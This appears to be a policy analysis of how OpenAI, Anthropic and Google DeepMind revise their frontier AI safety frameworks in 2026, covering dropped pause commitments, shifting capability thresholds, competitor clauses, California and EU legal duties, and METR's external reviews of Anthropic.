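OpenAI faced the same kind of decision about cyberattacks. On 7 August 2026, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* that it could not rule out "critical" cyber capabilities in an unreleased model called Astra. In the 2025 framework, that level includes finding and exploiting unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI had reached this conclusion only the night before, after a few days of tests and expert assessments, so its public warning was admirably quick. The framework also requires OpenAI to halt development at the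 critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Finding that it cannot rule out that level can therefore delay a model, which gives a company under commercial pressure a reason to avoid the finding. By November OpenAI had a public model under the Astra name, so any delay lasted a few months at most.

### Dropping the promise to pause

Until February 2026, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) publicly committed the company not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that keep the risk acceptable. If the safeguards weren't ready, the company would have to stop, whatever its competitors did. Version 3.0 removed that commitment. The policy now lists what Anthropic plans to do by itself in one column and what it thinks the whole industry should do in another, and Anthropic promises to do only what is in the first.

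Anthropic's main reason is a collective action problem. Total risk depends on every developer, and if the most careful one pauses, the others continue and the least careful sets the pace. The developer that paused can also no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Anthropic concedes that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

The argument is coherent, since a pause by one company would do little to prevent a biological attack if the attacker could use an equally capable model from another. Withdrawing a promise openly also has some merit compared with keeping one that the company expects to break.

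But any developer that considers itself more careful than its rivals could use this argument to justify almost any release, and several could believe this about themselves at once. The argument also leaves out how a firm promise influences others. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, reports that these voluntary frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. Most of that influence came while Anthropic still promised to pause. If the leading example of a binding commitment becomes conditional, legislators and rivals may also settle for conditional commitments.

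The stronger objection is that Anthropic gains commercially from not having to stop, and it also decides whether a pause would make the world safer. It could have kept the promise and added a narrow exception, such as one requiring the Trust's agreement and published evidence that a specific rival was about to release something comparable.

The new policy contains a weaker form of this. When Anthropic believes the industry's overall risk is high and relies heavily on the argument that its own models add little to that risk, the board and the Trust must both approve the risk report. Anthropic must also publish its comparison with competitors and describe what it has done to warn the public. Version 3.1 adds that Anthropic can pause whenever it thinks it should, which it could already do.

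Version 3.0 also changed what counts as adequate protection. Earlier versions had "AI Safety Levels" with specific lists of controls, which Anthropic came to find too rigid. Under the new policy, a developer should make a strong argument that the risk is low, by whatever means. This approach will go out of date more slowly than a list of controls. It is also less repeatable, as the company admits, because developers may have very different ideas of a good argument.

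### Do companies move thresholds as they approach them?

Critics suspect that developers relax a rule when it is about to cost them something. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, expects companies to modify thresholds that their models cross without visible harm. Anthropic's record gives some support to this view:

- In May 2025 the company excluded sophisticated insiders from its security standard eight days before that standard first applied to a model.
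- On 10 February 2026 it wrote that ruling out its threshold for AI research was becoming harder and "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later it dropped the promise to pause.
- It revised the AI research threshold in April and July 2026, and announced in November that it had met it.

The company gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good. For the first change, it argued that the biological threat comes from large numbers of people getting past a model's safeguards, which is more likely to happen through a clever prompt than through theft by an employee. People also learn what a threshold means in practice as they get close to it, so even revisions made in good faith will tend to come when they look suspicious.

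The timing of the changes alone therefore can't settle the question, and their direction is more informative. A company that is honestly learning from experience should sometimes find that a rule is too weak. Anthropic has tightened its rules several times, mainly by adding thresholds and giving the Trust more power over outside reviews. But each time it clearly changed a rule that a model was about to trigger, it made the rule easier to satisfy. The best evidence on the other side is that the company accepted costly safeguards for Opus 4 before anyone had shown that the model needed them.

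The AI research threshold is meant to identify when AI dramatically speeds up the development of better AI, since every other danger could then arrive sooner. Although the threshold doesn't concern misuse, it shows how much a small clarification can matter. In February, the policy described this acceleration as compressing two years of progress into one. According to Anthropic, readers could take that to mean doubling either the progress of the models or the productivity of researchers. Version 3.1 specified that it meant the progress of the models.

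These thresholds are very different. In the policy's own example, computing power triples in a normal year and algorithms become three times as efficient, for a combined ninefold gain. Doubling the rate means fitting two such years into one, an 81-fold gain. If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to improve 27-fold, which is three normal years of progress. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, which limits the effect of speeding up their work. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple economic model in which the speed-up in researchers' work must be the square of the speed-up in algorithmic progress, so tripling the pace of progress would require researchers to work nine times as fast. A company whose researchers had become twice as productive might have crossed the February threshold on one reading, but would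 be far from the April one.

The July revision narrowed the threshold again. The threshold isn't met if AI speeds up research but something else slows it down, so that the overall pace stays the same. Anthropic reasons that such a trend might continue instead of accelerating. It also wrote that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize", having worded it three different ways in five months.

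Companies could address much of the suspicion about these changes by waiting 90 days before loosening a threshold or safeguard, unless an outside reviewer agrees that the change is urgent. They could still correct mistakes, but they would have less to gain from loosening a rule just before it would constrain them.

### Clauses about less careful competitors

OpenAI's framework lets it loosen its safeguards if another developer releases a model with high or critical capabilities and without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened, judge that loosening its safeguards won't meaningfully increase the overall risk, and announce the change publicly. Its safeguards must also remain more protective than the other developer's.

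The reasoning and its weakness both resemble Anthropic's. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least careful developer, but not a gradual decline in safeguards. If safeguards were rated from 0 to 10, and OpenAI was at 9 when a rival released a similar model at 4, OpenAI could drop to 5. A third company with the same clause could then do the same, and the worst developer would have set the standard for everyone. The main protection against this is the requirement that overall risk must not rise, and OpenAI judges for itself whether it meets that requirement.

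Version 2.0 of Google DeepMind's framework was vaguer than OpenAI's clause. It described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and warned that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted them too. It did not require the company to announce a change or to keep its safeguards stronger than a rival's. OpenAI's clause is preferable for outsiders because they would at least be able to see when it was used.

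Anthropic has reversed the clause since February. By default it makes no unilateral promise to pause, but it accepts stricter duties in two situations. If it has clear evidence that it is well ahead of everyone else, it will delay development until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with a comparable model has contained the risk, it will delay until it matches them. It will also make a "significant effort" to copy a competitor's better safeguard when this is no more expensive, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

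The first two situations are both unlikely. If each of five competitors has an independent 80% chance of being careful enough, the chance that all five are is about 33%, and Anthropic would also need strong evidence that they are. A close race in which some companies are careful and others aren't is more likely, and the policy requires no delay in that case.

### What the law requires when a framework changes

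Until recently, a company could change or abandon its framework without breaking any law, but California and the EU now place some legal limits on this.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. They must review the framework at least once a year and, within 30 days of any material change, publish the new version and a justification. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, unless the statements were reasonable and made in good faith. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

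The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI dates from July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but it gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the AI Act, and all three of these companies have signed. A signatory must reassess its framework at least every 12 months, or sooner if it has reason to think the framework has become inadequate. Each update needs a version number, a date and an explanation of what changed and why. The signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office the new version within five business days, and publish a summary if this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. Under the AI Act, fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

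For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $600 million, compared with $1 million per violation in California. The code also has a rule, which Anthropic dropped from its own policy, that signatories should proceed with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They set the criteria themselves, but the AI Office can ask to see the reasoning.

The Californian and EU rules require companies to review and follow their frameworks and explain changes. Californian officials can punish a company that ignores its published framework, but they can't stop it from publishing a weaker one with a justification. The EU has stronger grounds to object to a weaker framework, because its code calls for frameworks at least as good as current best practice. Neither set of rules contains a numerical threshold for biological or cyber misuse that a company couldn't revise.

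The companies have also begun to separate their legal documents from their voluntary ones. OpenAI (2026) published a *Frontier Governance Framework* in May to show how it meets the Californian and European rules. The document has its own sections on how the company approves updates to it and assesses it. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic likewise uses separate documents for legal requirements that go beyond its Responsible Scaling Policy. This separation keeps the voluntary policies short and readable, but it could also leave the most ambitious promises in the documents that regulators have the least power to enforce.

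### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Outside reviewers can check whether a company's evidence supports its conclusions, which the legal duties barely address. METR has done this most thoroughly for Anthropic. Its reviews concern AI research and Anthropic's own models, not biological or cyber misuse, but the method would work for any threshold.

In February 2026 Anthropic concluded that there was very little risk of catastrophe from its models automating research. METR (2026) agreed with the conclusion but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey that METR thought revealed little, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model, and would probably have disagreed without it.

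METR's independence has varied between reviews. Its October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), discloses that Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part, but did neither. The reviewers worked only from the company's report. For its next assessment, METR had much more access, including test scores for unreleased models and interviews with staff, but it didn't try those models itself.

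That assessment led to a disagreement about the size of the speed-up from AI. Anthropic's public report in August described it as "not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two and added that the company might plausibly exceed it. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

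The measurement is too imprecise for a firm threshold of two. METR's main estimate for the increase in the pace of progress was 1.9, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and most fitted the data about equally well. Two careful assessors with the same data could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether Anthropic had met its threshold. Cotra, who has colleagues at METR but didn't work on the assessment, read the published version and judged that the company had already crossed it.

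Readers can't check much of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. That is a reasonable concern, and the redacted evidence is both hazardous information and a trade secret. Sam McCandlish, the company's responsible scaling officer, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

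In early November, Anthropic wrote in a filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, five days after METR published its findings, the company said it had met the threshold, based on what it expected from future models. It is hard to tell whether METR's work hastened this, because the first filing came before the findings were public.

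Meeting the threshold triggers additional requirements under the policy, but not a pause. If a risk report covers such a model and has significant redactions, at least one outside reviewer must now see a nearly complete version and comment publicly. The reviewer can't have a financial interest in Anthropic and must be approved by the Trust. The commitments about competitors also begin to apply.

METR can't compel Anthropic to do any of this, or to correct the August report. Its influence comes from publishing a disagreement that employees, investors and officials can read. A regulator who wanted to go further would struggle to call the August statement false, since 1.97 is less than two.
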